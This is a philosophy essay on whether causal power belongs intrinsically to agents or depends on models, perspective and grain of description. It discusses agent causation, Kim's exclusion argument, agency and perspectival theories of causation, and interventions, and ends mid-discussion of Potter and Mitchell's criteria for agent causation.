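# Whether causality is an intrinsic feature of agents or a feature of how we model them

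## What is in dispute when we ask whether an agent's causality is its own?

An agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts from roughly this definition. When an agent acts, something happens because of it, such as a door opening or a rival backing off. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what sort of fact that "because" expresses. Some hold that the causal power belongs to the agent whatever anyone thinks of it, much as a stone has its mass. Others hold that it appears only relative to something else, such as the standpoint of a deliberating creature, a choice of variables or a scale of description. Biologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have since joined the argument, partly because several want to measure causal power and need to know what they would be measuring.

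The phrase "whether causality is intrinsic to agents" covers several questions, and a small example is enough to pull them apart.

### Four questions about a lamp

A person comes home at dusk, presses a wall switch, and the lamp lights. One can ask:

- Would causal relations like the one between the closing circuit and the light exist if nobody ever acted?
- Was the cause the person, or her neurons?
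- Is she an agent by nature, or only under a description that somebody finds useful?
- If we put a number on her causal power over the lamp, does the number depend on the measurer's choices?

Lightning can close a circuit as well as a finger can, which suggests that causes do not need agents. Causal perspectivalists are less sure, because they think the distinction between cause and effect depends on the situation of a creature that deliberates and acts. *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (Price, 2014) defends such a view against the charge that it makes causation implausibly subjective.

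In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) ask whether an organism causes an effect or some neural activity inside it does. The worry, which philosophers call the exclusion argument, is that if neurons are enough to move a person's finger, the person has nothing left to do.

Philosophers disagree about what makes something an agent. Suppose a light sensor, rather than a person, switches on a lamp at dusk. Instrumentalists, following Daniel Dennett, would call the sensor an agent if doing so helped to predict what it does. For realists, the answer depends on whether the sensor has the right internal states. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that deciding whether a system is an agent requires a frame, meaning prior choices about, for example, the system's boundary and what counts as a goal.

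A dimmer with four settings (off, low, medium and high) illustrates the question about numbers. Suppose we measure her power by how many outcomes she can choose between. If we record each setting separately, she has four outcomes, or two bits of information (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer). If we record only "lit" or "dark", she has two outcomes, or one bit.

Answering "yes" to one of these questions leaves the others open. Even if circuits would light lamps in a world without agents, that does not help us decide whether the person or her neurons moved her finger, because a neural firing's effect on a finger can be as objective as a person's. Nor does it help us decide what counts as an agent. She might press the switch with a stick, an example that Abel and colleagues take from the physicist Niels Bohr. Whether the stick is part of the agent plausibly depends on where we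 draw the boundary, but the stick pushes the switch wherever we draw it.

Now suppose she is an agent by nature. She is still one during a power cut, but nothing she does at the switch affects the lamp, so a sensible measure of her power over it should give zero. The dimmer shows that such a measure can depend on the measurer's categories without casting doubt on the claim that she caused the light.

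### The person or the events in her

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a cause is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists events, facts and the values of variables among the candidates. Defenders of agent causation add the agent. They claim that an agent as a whole, and not only events or parts inside it, causes its actions. Defenders of the rival view, event causation, claim that actions are caused by events or states, such as a neural firing or a belief.

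The modern form of agent causation goes back to the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid's *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). In *On the Liberty of Moral Agents*, Reid defines the liberty of a moral agent as "a power over the determinations of his own will". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* explains that this includes the power to refrain from willing. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the idea in 1964 and treated the agent's causal power as something that no account in terms of events can replace.

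Reid believed firmly that persons are causes, but his version has an odd consequence for a world without agents. In his strict sense of the word, only a being that exerts active power is a cause, and he thought that only beings with will and understanding have such power. A world with no such beings, not even God, would therefore contain no causes.

Event causation is by far the more widely held view today. In its usual form, it holds that the person's desire for light and her belief that the switch will provide it cause her finger to move. They have to cause the movement in the right way, but defenders have had trouble saying what the right way is. The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens by itself. Loosening his grip was not something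 the climber did, even though a suitable mental state caused it.

Agent-causalists have a broader complaint. Potter and Mitchell point out that an agent is not identical with any particular belief or desire, so if beliefs and desires settle everything that happens, the agent plays no part. In reply to a related complaint, the philosopher Alfred Mele argues that no mental state needs to play the part of the agent, because the agent is the human being who acts.

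In 1952, the English philosopher C. D. Broad raised a difficulty for agent-causalists. If the cause is a persisting person, why did the lamp light at 6.02, when she also existed at 6.01? One could answer that she decided at 6.02, but a decision looks like an event. This answer therefore makes it hard to resist an argument, discussed by the philosopher Randolph Clarke, that a thing has its causal powers in virtue of its properties, so causation by a thing reduces to causation by events. It seems hard for agent-causalists to explain the timing without making her decision the cause.

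### Four ways of having a property

If we grant that she has causal power over the lamp, we still have to say what sort of property that power is. At least four answers are possible, and "intrinsic" is only one of them.

Her mass is intrinsic, meaning she has it because of how she is, independently of her surroundings and of any observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) quotes a test from the philosopher David Lewis. If a thing has an intrinsic property, so does every perfect duplicate of it, wherever the duplicate is. Her weight fails this test, since a duplicate of her on the moon would weigh about a sixth as much. Weight is therefore relational, but it is still objective.

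Velocity has a value only relative to a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and anyone can work out one value from the other. Being a weed, by contrast, is a property that observers impose, and no rule converts one observer's judgement into another's. A gardener who wants a dandelion gone considers it a weed, while his neighbour considers it food, and no further fact about the plant or the soil makes one of them right.

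A rough way to tell these apart is to ask what would have to change for the property to change. An object's mass changes only if the object itself does, but its weight can change with its surroundings and its velocity with the choice of reference frame. A plant can become a weed, or stop being one, when somebody's wishes change.

Like her weight, her power to turn on the lamp depends on her surroundings. If a perfect duplicate of her pressed the switch in a house with the electricity off, the lamp would stay dark. The power is therefore not intrinsic, but this result does not depend on any observer. So showing that a causal power depends on its surroundings does not show that it depends on an observer, which needs a separate argument.

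A property can be both relational and intrinsic. Having longer legs than arms is a relation, but one between a person's own parts. The effects of a person's neurons on one another are relations of this kind too, so a measure that counts only a system's power over itself might still pick out something intrinsic to it.

Abel and colleagues borrow the phrase "reference frame" from physics, but they also call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary. If agency is relative to a frame in the way velocity is, there should be a rule for converting a judgment about agency made in one frame into the judgment made in another. Without such a rule, whether something is an agent seems more like whether a plant is a weed.

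### "Intrinsic" in integrated information theory

Proponents of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, use "intrinsic" differently. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) note in *Only what exists can cause* that an intrinsic property is commonly understood as one that inheres in a thing, whereas in their theory "intrinsic" means "for itself" or "from within". According to the theory, something that exists intrinsically exists from its own perspective, while everything else exists only for some observer.

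Tononi and colleagues use a quantity called integrated information, or φ, to decide which systems exist for themselves. It measures how much of a system's cause-effect power over itself is lost when the system is cut where the cut matters least. Among overlapping candidates, only the system with the highest φ exists for itself.

A thing can be intrinsic in one sense but not the other. A rock, for example, has its mass in itself but does not exist for itself. The parts of the human body work closely together, but Tononi and colleagues expect φ to be highest in a region of the cortex. If they are right, the body as a whole exists only for observers.

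Existing for itself does not pass Lewis's duplicate test. A set of neurons has this status only if no overlapping set has a higher φ. An exact duplicate of the set could therefore lose the status if it were wired into a larger, more integrated network, even though nothing inside it had changed. The philosopher Theodore Sider makes a similar point about everyday properties. All of a house except one brick would be a house if it stood alone, and the only reason it isn't one is that the last brick is attached. This doesn't refute the theory, but it means that when its proponents call causal power intrinsic, they are not claiming that it is intrinsic in the way mass is.

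### Interventions and causal models

Observation alone can mislead us about what causes what. Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm, so the needle's movement and the storm go together, but turning the needle won't cause a storm. Turning it by hand is an intervention, in which we set a variable from outside to see what changes as a result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for a proper intervention. For the switch and the lamp, the intervention must take over the switch completely, affect the lamp only through the switch, have no cause that also affects the lamp by another route, and leave the lamp's other causes unchanged. If her elbow knocks a second switch on the way to the first, the test is invalid.

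These conditions do not mention people. A falling branch could satisfy them, which is why many who explain causes through interventions see no need for agents in the explanation. But because the conditions use causal words, they cannot explain causation in terms of anything more basic.

A causal model is a set of variables with rules that say how each responds to interventions on the others. A model of the lamp needs only two rules, with 1 for "on" or "working" and 0 for "off" or "broken":

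- Current = Mains × Switch
- Light = Current × Bulb

When the mains, switch and bulb are all at 1, the light is at 1. To model cutting the wire, we replace the rule for the current with "Current = 0" and leave the other rules alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains this procedure with a gas grill. The light goes to 0 but the switch stays at 1, because changes travel only from causes to effects.

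In this model the switch is not a direct cause of the light, because the current comes between them. If we drop the current and write "Light = Mains × Switch × Bulb", the switch becomes a direct cause, although the wiring is unchanged. Whether something is a direct cause therefore depends on which variables the model includes. In both models, the switch makes a difference to the light. A model is a representation, and in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* McDonald asks what makes one apt for analysing causation.

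### Grain, and a table for two switches

Grain is the size of the units and time steps at which we describe a system. To see what it does, take two switches, A and B, and a clock. At every tick, each switch moves to the position that the other one had just before. A transition probability matrix is a table that gives the probability of each next state of a system from each present state. For the two switches it looks like this, with A's position first:

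| Present state | Next: off, off | Next: off, on | Next: on, off | Next: on, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off, on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| on, off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| on, on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every entry is 0 or 1 because the switches never fail. If each switch copied the other correctly only 90% of the time, independently, the row for "off, on" would be 0.09, 0.01, 0.81 and 0.09.

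Watching may not be enough to fill in the table. If both switches start off, they stay off forever, and an observer learns only the top row. To learn the other rows, we have to intervene and set the switches to each of the four states.

We can also describe the two switches at a coarser grain by recording only how many are on. There are then three states (none, one and two), and each leads to itself with probability 1. The count never changes, though the individual switches may be flipping at every tick.

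Lengthening the time step to two ticks removes the influence between the switches. After two ticks each switch is back where it began, so the table for that step has 1s down its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Setting A changes B one step later in the original table, but changes only A in the two-tick table. Both tables are correct. If we set A on and off equally often and measure its influence on B, we get one bit with the short step and zero with the long one. Tononi and colleagues believe that the grain at which φ is highest is privileged, and that the choice of grain is not up to the observer.

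## Would there be causes in a world without agents?

Most people would say that meteorites made craters on the Moon long before anyone could see them. If causes depend in some way on agents, it is hard to see how that could be true. The idea that causes depend on agents came from a problem about physics.

### Physics without causes

In 1912, Bertrand Russell argued in *On the Notion of Cause* that philosophers would do better without the word "cause". Physicists, he thought, had already stopped looking for causes. Rovelli (2022) similarly argues in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* that the elementary laws of physics describe regularities and don't contain the notion of a cause. These laws also don't distinguish the past from the future, whereas causation has a direction: the eruption of Vesuvius caused the destruction of Pompeii, not the other way around.

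Suppose a puck slides over frictionless ice at 2 metres per second. If x₀ is its position now and x₁ its position a second later, then

x₁ = x₀ + 2

If a puck slides at a constant 2 metres per second, its position one second from now is x₁ = x₀ + 2, so a puck at the 3-metre mark will reach the 5-metre mark. We can also rearrange the equation as x₀ = x₁ − 2 and work out the earlier position from the later one, so nothing in the equation makes the earlier position the cause.

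According to *Causation and the Agent's Point of View* (Álvarez Toledo, 2014), Russell thought we still believe in causes because we project the pattern of our own actions, in which a wish leads to a result, onto sequences in nature. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach thought that talk of causes fades as knowledge grows. At first we say that acid causes litmus to turn red, and later we regard turning litmus red as a property of the acid.

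The American philosopher Nancy Cartwright replied in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) that without causes we cannot tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. Rovelli illustrates her point with lung cancer, which is correlated with both smoking and being in hospital. To see how correlations alone could mislead us, suppose half of a town's 1,000 inhabitants smoke, and 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer. All 55 people with lung cancer go into hospital, along with 45 people who have something else. So 55% of the people in hospital have lung cancer and nobody outside does, a much stronger correlation than the one with smoking. Yet closing the hospital would still leave 55 cases, while stopping anyone from taking up smoking would leave 10.

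Cartwright concluded that causal laws are part of nature, but Rovelli thinks her example shows less. Cats do not appear in the elementary laws either, but they exist and we need the word. Russell can therefore be right about the elementary laws even if Cartwright is right that we need causes. But if those laws do not distinguish smoking from going into hospital, or causes from effects, something else must account for these distinctions.

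### Causes as ways of getting things done

In 1993 the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed an agency theory of causation, in which an event A causes a distinct event B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. On this theory, smoking causes cancer because avoiding smoking is a way of avoiding cancer. Hospital stays are also associated with cancer, but they don't cause it, because staying out of hospital isn't a way of avoiding it.

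Menzies and Price compared causation to colour. A tomato is red because it tends to look red to people with ordinary eyesight, and animals with different eyes may not see it that way. We are right to call tomatoes red, but we cannot explain what redness is without mentioning creatures that see. Menzies and Price thought that, in the same way, we cannot explain what causation is without mentioning creatures that act.

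Álvarez Toledo takes the comparison to imply that a universe without perceivers would have no colours and a universe without agents would have no causes. This does not seem to follow. A glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile, and a tomato in a world without perceivers would still look red to us if we were there. Similarly, deflecting a meteorite would have been a way of preventing a crater on the Moon even though nobody was around to do it.

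The theory also requires agents and observers to assign different probabilities to the same thing. An observer who learns that one of the townspeople is in hospital should think it 55% likely that he has lung cancer. But if we pick an inhabitant at random and put him in hospital ourselves, the probability that he has lung cancer stays at 5.5%, the figure for the whole town. Price, in *The practical arrow*, recalls that he and Menzies used probabilities assessed from an agent's standpoint to deal with spurious correlations.

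### What a deliberating agent holds fixed

This does not yet explain why causation runs in one direction. Beebee (2015), in *Causation, Projection, Inference, and Agency*, points out that we infer causes from effects as readily as effects from causes. A householder who hears a window break infers that there is an intruder, and a driver who presses the brake expects the car to stop. The philosopher David Hume, who traced our idea of causation to such habits of inference, stipulated that causes come before their effects.

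In 1929, the English philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that the direction of causation comes from deliberation. Beebee illustrates his idea with a bet. Someone backed a horse yesterday, has not heard the result and thinks it 25% likely that the horse won. She is wondering whether to book a holiday that she can afford only if it did. From her point of view, the probability stays at 25% whether she books the holiday or tears up her betting slip. Finding out that the horse won would change it, but she can only decide to find out the result, whatever it is.

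*Causal Perspectivalism* (Price, 2005) bases its account of causation on this idea. A person deciding whether to press a light switch holds fixed what has already happened, such as whether she replaced the bulb last week. She treats as open what she will do and whatever depends on it. With the past fixed, only later events can vary with her choice, so she thinks of influence as running from the present to the future. Price thinks we see the rest of the world in the same way, including events that nobody chooses.

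One might object that our choices are often evidence about the past. Price's example is a woman who chooses a kind of doughnut that people from Berlin tend to like. To an onlooker, her choice is evidence that she grew up in Berlin. But even if she had forgotten where she grew up, it would make no sense for her to choose the doughnut in order to have grown up there, because a choice made for that reason would no longer be good evidence of a Berlin childhood.

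### Creatures that remember the future

Price's best-known argument involves entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy and matter have spread out. Entropy increases towards what we call the future, and many physicists and philosophers think this is why we remember the past but not the future. Ismael (2015) sets out the argument in *How do causes depend on us?*. Price imagines a distant region of the universe where entropy increases in the opposite direction. Intelligent creatures there would probably remember what we call the future and try to influence what we call the past. Where we say that A causes B, they would say that B causes A. Price holds that their perspective would be as valid as ours, in which case neither direction belongs to the events themselves.

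The English philosopher Michael Dummett gave a reason to doubt this in 1964. In a passage that Price quotes, he imagines intelligent trees that can observe the world but not act on it, and that experience events in reverse order. They would see a sapling shrink to a pip and an apple form around the pip. The apple would then roll along the ground and leap onto a branch. Only what the trees saw afterwards would explain why the apple began to roll when it did. Dummett concluded that the asymmetry between cause and effect is in nature and that even creatures that never act could discover it, though he accepted that our own concept of cause is tied to intentional action.

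Rovelli supports a similar conclusion with the example of a stone that falls into a pond and makes waves. If the stone had not fallen and we hold the pond's past fixed, the water stays calm. If we instead hold its future fixed, undisturbed water must somehow have produced circular waves. The elementary laws allow this, but it is extremely improbable because water tends to settle. This difference between the two cases does not depend on anyone deliberating.

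This weakens Price's argument. Creatures with a reversed sense of time would see ripples in our pond converge and throw out a stone, a strong hint that the pond's processes ran against their own. But Rovelli agrees with Price that the direction matters to us because we make choices and can affect only the future. He also thinks that when two particles collide without generating heat, the direction of causation comes entirely from us.

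Now suppose that the stone had no more energy than the random thermal motion of the water. Its fall would leave no detectable trace, and Rovelli concludes that in a world at thermal equilibrium causation would have no direction. Such a world could not contain agents either, because making a choice uses up free energy (energy available to do work). The early Moon also had no agents, but the meteorites that struck it were far from equilibrium with its surface, so on Rovelli's account they caused the craters.

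### A machine that learns about a hill

If causation depends on an agent's point of view, the agent may not have to be anything like a human being. In *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, Milburn and Shrapnel (2020) describe a simple machine that they think has the required point of view. It has sensors, which the world changes, and actuators, which change the world. It also has a memory, a learning machine and a power supply.

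In the main example, the machine fires particles at a small energy hill. Particles with too little energy to cross the hill come back, and the rest end up in an absorber on the far side. Suppose each particle has either 1 or 3 units of energy and crossing the hill takes 2.

From outside, we see only a source of particles, not the machine's records. If the source emits both kinds equally often, 50 out of 100 particles return and 50 reach the absorber, carrying 150 units of energy. The average energy of a particle is 2 units, and our uncertainty about the next one is one bit. The power supply then drives the source until 95% of its particles have low energy. Only 5 in 100 cross the hill, so the absorber receives 15 units instead of 150. The average energy falls to 1.1 units and our uncertainty to about 0.29 bits, while the entropy of the surroundings rises to compensate. Milburn and Shrapnel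 claim that this description needs thermodynamics but no causes.

From inside, the same events look like learning. The machine writes a 1 in its actuator record when it emits a low-energy particle and a 0 when it emits a high-energy one. It writes a 1 in its sensor record when a particle comes back and a 0 when none does. Its first six trials might look like this:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
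|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator record | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sensor record | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The learning machine receives a reward for each 1 in the sensor record. It detects the match between the two rows and uses its power supply to emit more low-energy particles, which is the change we saw from outside. Small errors are unavoidable, so some high-energy particles still get through. In effect, the machine has learned that there is a hill. An identical machine elsewhere would almost certainly have a different string of 1s and 0s, but it would learn the same relation. Milburn and Shrapnel call causal relations perspectival because, in their view, these relations hold between records inside a particular agent. They add that the records are physical states, as objective as anything outside the machine.

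The same kind of machine could also learn more complicated relations. Give it two actuators, each of which it can set to 0 or 1, and a world that returns 1 only when the settings differ. With four possible pairs of settings, there are 16 rules that such a world might follow. The machine guesses a rule, predicts what its sensor will read and compares the prediction with the actual reading. Suppose it guesses that the world returns 1 only when both settings are 1. When it tries 0 and 1, it predicts a 0 but its sensor reads 1, so it tries another rule. Milburn and Shrapnel use a standard result from learning theory to work out how many trials, N, are enough:

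N ≥ (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + ln 16)

Here ε is the highest error rate we will accept in the machine's later predictions, and δ is the highest probability we will accept that its rule does worse than that. If ε is 10% and δ is 5%, 58 trials are enough.

A machine cannot learn causal relations from sensors alone. It also has to act. The light and temperature readings of a rover on Mars rise and fall together, but changes in the temperature reading do not cause changes in the light reading.

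The model lacks deliberation, which Ramsey and Price consider important. Milburn and Shrapnel admit that a machine that picks its actions at random can hardly be said to control them, and that their model is too simple to account for an agent's will. The model shows how a physical system could learn what follows from its actions, but not how it could regard its own choice as open.

### Does "doing work" already mean causing?

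Milburn and Shrapnel trace the direction of causation to the difference between actuators, which do work on the world, and sensors, which the world does work on. This difference sounds causal, and if it is, their explanation already assumes causation.

In physics, however, work is an amount of energy transferred, and Milburn and Shrapnel describe the difference between sensors and actuators in terms of free energy. A sensor starts in a low-energy state and gains energy when it responds to something, while an actuator starts in a high-energy state and loses energy when it acts. We can say how much energy a component had before and after an event without mentioning causes.

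But energy alone does not separate sensors from actuators. A set mousetrap stores energy in its spring and loses it when it snaps, so by this test it is an actuator. It can also detect mice, and to explain why, we have to add that the mouse sets it off. Milburn and Shrapnel include a condition of this kind, that the input that switches a sensor comes from outside the agent and the input that switches an actuator comes from inside. It is hard to understand "comes from" without thinking of causes.

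Milburn and Shrapnel could reply that a pulse "comes from outside" if it is outside the agent's boundary earlier and inside it later. This avoids causal words but relies on the difference between earlier and later, and they note that reversing time would turn sensors into actuators and vice versa. They answer that each agent has its own direction of time, in which its records accumulate. This seems to avoid the circularity, but records accumulate in that direction because of the entropy gradient, which any observer could in principle measure, so the explanation depends less on the agent's perspective than they suggest.

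I also doubt that the outside view is free of causes. Milburn and Shrapnel explain it by saying that we can reduce the heating of the absorber by doing work on the source. Under the agency theory, this is a causal claim because it relates a means to an end. An outside observer who controls the power supply is another agent, acting on different variables.

### Circularity, earthquakes and Woodward's objection

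The charge of circularity applies more directly to Menzies and Price's definition, because "bringing about" is itself a causal notion. They reply that we do not need a general concept of cause first, because we learn what it is to bring something about from the experience of acting and succeeding, much as a child learns what red is by seeing red things. This is a plausible account of how we get the concept, but it does not explain what causation is, just as an account of how people learn to recognise gold would not explain what gold is.

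Causes that nobody can manipulate raise a different problem. No one can make two continental plates slip to produce an earthquake. Álvarez Toledo gives the example of the Sun's mass, which affects the planets' orbits although we cannot change it. Menzies and Price answer this problem by arguing that such situations share intrinsic, non-causal features with situations we can manipulate. For instance, geologists can make blocks of rock slip in a laboratory, and an earthquake is like that on a larger scale.

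But a laboratory block resembles a geological fault in some ways and not in others. The friction between the surfaces matters and their colour does not, but it is hard to say why without saying that friction makes a difference to the slipping. Álvarez Toledo makes a related point. For colour, we can describe what is there without perceivers, namely electromagnetic waves. He thinks that Price should give a similar description of the world without causes, and that the most promising one, based on Mach's ideas, turns out to need causation. The entropy gradient can supply part of what is missing, because it helps to explain why effects come after causes, but it doesn't explain why friction matters and the colour of the surfaces doesn't.

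James Woodward objects that agents are irrelevant, and his conditions for an intervention do not mention people. Even when a human being carries out a manipulation, he writes, "it is the causal features of those manipulations" that matter.

A change to Milburn and Shrapnel's machine shows why this is a serious objection. Suppose the hill is replaced by a wall that goes up when the room is warm and comes down when it is cold. A wiring fault makes the machine emit low-energy particles when the room is warm and high-energy ones when it is cold. Its two records will match perfectly, as they did with the hill, yet a particle's energy makes no difference to whether it comes back. The machine is as much an agent as before, but the temperature affects both its action and the result.

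A perspectivalist can answer that the machine would find this out if it tried to use what it had learned. Once it emitted low-energy particles regardless of the temperature, many would fail to return. But this test works because the machine's actions no longer depend on the temperature, which is the sort of condition Woodward had in mind.

*Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent* (Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel, 2021) reports a further reply from Price, who calls interventions a "Trojan Horse" for those who want causation to be wholly objective. When we imagine intervening on something, we cut it off from its past and ask what would happen to its future. For example, we ask where the puck on the ice would be in a second if it were somewhere else now. We could equally ask where it would have been a second ago, and Price thinks we prefer the first question because of our position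 in time.

Woodward accepts that causal claims are relative to a choice of variables and a level of description, but he holds that once we have made that choice, what causes what is objective. Price later concluded that their views were not very different. This seems right about which things are causally connected, since neither thinks we can make smoking harmless by looking at it differently, but they still disagree about the direction of causation.

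### Three ways of depending on us

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what it means for causes to depend on us. Ismael distinguishes three possibilities:

- **Indexicals.** A word in the sentence changes its reference with the speaker or the occasion, as "now" does in "The meeting starts now."
- **Implicit relativisation.** The truth of a claim depends on something that the sentence leaves out. Whether a shop is nearby depends on where the speaker is.
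- **Pragmatic dependence.** The claim is only about the world, but facts about us explain why we are interested in that feature of the world and not in another.

Price compares causes to foreigners, since a person is foreign only from the point of view of another country. Ismael thinks this is the wrong comparison and causation depends on us only pragmatically. Anyone who can use the word "foreigner" knows that a traveller becomes one by crossing a border. But competent speakers would not know how to interpret a headline announcing the discovery of creatures for whom effects precede causes. When Ismael described such creatures to students and friends, their reactions were divided. The poll was informal, but it suggests that ordinary usage has no rule for the case.

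She prefers a comparison with water, taken from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose that a different liquid fills the lakes on another planet and that its inhabitants drink it and call it "water". Most people judge that it is not water. Similarly, a relation may guide the decisions of Price's creatures as causation guides ours without being causation. On this reading the meteorites did cause the craters, since "cause" refers to a relation that existed before anyone had a use for it. Evans and colleagues disagree, because they believe that an agency account needs agents of some kind, though not necessarily human ones.

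Yet Ismael agrees with Price that the direction of causation is not fundamental. She compares it to simultaneity in relativity, where two events can be simultaneous in one frame of reference and not in another. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, she suggests that the direction comes from our choice of which variables to set from outside and which to leave free to respond. If we set the puck's earlier position, the later one responds, and if we set the later position, the earlier one does. The way the two positions vary together does not depend on this choice.

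If she is right, the direction of causation is more like velocity than like being a weed, because there should be a rule for converting one point of view into the other. But the rule cannot be as simple as reversing every arrow. In the barometer example, falling air pressure causes both the needle's movement and the storm. If we reverse both arrows, the needle and the storm become separate causes of the pressure, and separate causes need not go together. Creatures with a reversed sense of time would therefore have to add another link between the needle and the storm. Ismael herself warns that choosing a direction of time is not enough to derive causal models from fundamental physics.

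### Agreement about what an animal did

Suppose a dog's tail knocks a vase off a table. Evans and colleagues argue that even if causes depend on perspective, whether the dog broke the vase is not a matter of opinion. Agents share a perspective, in their terms, if they have the same kinds of sensors, actuators and learning machines. Such agents should arrive at the same causal model of whatever they are studying, apart from small errors, and so will agree about what causes what.

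Evans and colleagues add that an agent's perspective depends on its abilities as well as its position in time. An agent that could only emit and detect light would learn only about things that affect light. If a dog's bark frightened off a cat, this agent would see the cat run without knowing why. It would know less than we do, but it would have no grounds for denying that the bark was the cause. Scientific instruments can extend what an agent detects and changes, but Evans and colleagues think no instrument could give it a view from no perspective.

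Agents who share a perspective can agree about a cause and all be wrong, but they can test their causal beliefs by acting on them. If the dog's owner ties the dog up and the vases keep falling, she has reason to look for another cause, even if her friends still blame the dog.

Real disagreement about the direction of causation would require agents in regions where entropy increases in opposite directions. Every animal we know of lives on the same entropy gradient as we do, so a perspectivalist can say as firmly as anyone else that the dog broke the vase. An observer who tracks the dog's muscles will say that certain contractions moved the tail and broke the vase. She shares our direction of time, so we cannot use perspectivalism about direction to decide whether to call the dog or its muscles the cause.

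## Can a whole organism cause what its parts do not?

A physiologist could trace the movement of the dog's tail back to muscles and nerve cells without mentioning the dog. That brings back the worry that an agent's parts cause everything the agent seems to cause, so the agent itself causes nothing.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument about mental states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents it as a conflict between four claims. For a person who presses a light switch, they are:

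1. Her wish for light causes her finger to move.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so some physical event in her body is enough to move the finger.
3. Her wish is distinct from that physical event.
4. An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless two independent causes happen to coincide, as when lightning strikes a barn just as somebody drops a match in it.

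Her wish depends on her brain, so it is not an independent cause, and the four claims cannot all be true. Each is plausible by itself. The success of neuroscience supports the second, for example, and denying the fourth would mean accepting that every action has two sufficient causes. If we replace "her wish" with "the person as a whole", the same argument threatens agent causation.

Kim (2006) argues in *Emergence* that the problem remains even if her wish is supposed to cause only another mental state, such as a decision, and nothing physical. A decision also depends on a brain state, and bringing about a mental state requires bringing about a suitable physical one, just as we take ibuprofen to get rid of a pain. So the wish could cause the decision only by causing a brain state, and the brain state underlying the wish already seems to be enough to cause that one.

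Kim saves some mental causes by giving up the third claim. He defines pain by what it does, as a state that injury typically causes and that typically makes an animal avoid things. If a neural state fits this description, an occurrence of pain is an occurrence of that neural state and has the same causal powers. Kim doubted that this worked for how pain feels. Even where it does work, the causal power belongs to a neural state rather than to the agent, as agent-causalists wanted.

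### Three threats to the agent

Potter and Mitchell describe three threats to agent causation. The first is Kim's argument, which reduces the organism to a lower level. It describes the whole organism in terms of its atoms, and the atoms seem to cause everything the organism does. The second is reduction to a part, as when a neuroscientist credits a movement to one circuit in the brain. The circuit is only part of the organism, whatever the scale of description. Potter and Mitchell think event causation also reduces the cause to a part, since it credits the action to a belief or a desire. The third is that the environment might determine everything the organism does, in which case a dog would be no more the source of its movements than a weathervane is.

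They also ask why anyone who treats neurons rather than beliefs as causes should stop at neurons. Neurons are made of molecules, and molecules of smaller things, so if a person has no causal power because her parts do the causing, her neurons seem to have none either.

The philosopher Timothy O'Connor defends agent causation by treating the agent's power as basic. In a passage that Potter and Mitchell quote, he calls it "ontologically primitive", although it depends on the agent's physical structure. If he is right, a complete list of the powers of a person's particles would leave out one of the powers that move her finger. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.

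Potter and Mitchell want to keep that physical picture. They argue that an agent's power consists in how the organism's physical parts work together and in the history that shaped them. This account needs no new force in the brain, but they still have to explain why such a power does not simply belong to the parts.

### Eight criteria and a swimming bacterium

They propose eight criteria, which overlap a good deal. Roughly grouped by the threat that each one is meant to answer, they are:

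| Threat | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary, and work to stay out of equilibrium with the surroundings |
| The environment | Persistence | Lasting long enough to have effects |
| The environment | Endogenous activity | Starting some activity from within |
| A part | Holistic integration | Parts whose effects depend on the rest of the system |
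| A part | Agent-level normativity | Things that are good or bad for the whole system |
| A lower level | Low-level indeterminacy | Microscopic states that do not settle what happens next |
| A lower level | Multiple realisability | Different microscopic states that have the same effect |
| A lower level | Historicity | A past that explains why the system responds as it does |

A bacterium swimming towards food has a membrane that shields it from much of what happens around it. When a food molecule binds to the outer end of a receptor, the receptor changes shape and alters the chemistry inside the cell, although the molecule itself stays outside. The cell also keeps working when nothing stimulates it, and it keeps its organisation while replacing its atoms. Brains, too, are active without outside stimulation. Potter and Mitchell cite imaging research in which a task typically changed activity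 in the relevant areas by only 1–2% of the background level. These facts make it unlikely that the environment alone determines what an organism does.

The objection that an organism's parts do all the causing is harder to answer, because biologists can trace a pathway that seems to cause the bacterium's swimming. It runs from the receptor, through a chain of chemical signals, to the flagellum that propels the cell. But the cell's response to food also depends on its metabolic state. As a simplified example, suppose that hungry bacteria swim towards food and well-fed ones swim at random. An experimenter who tested only hungry bacteria would conclude that the pathway controls the swimming by itself, because she had held metabolic state constant.

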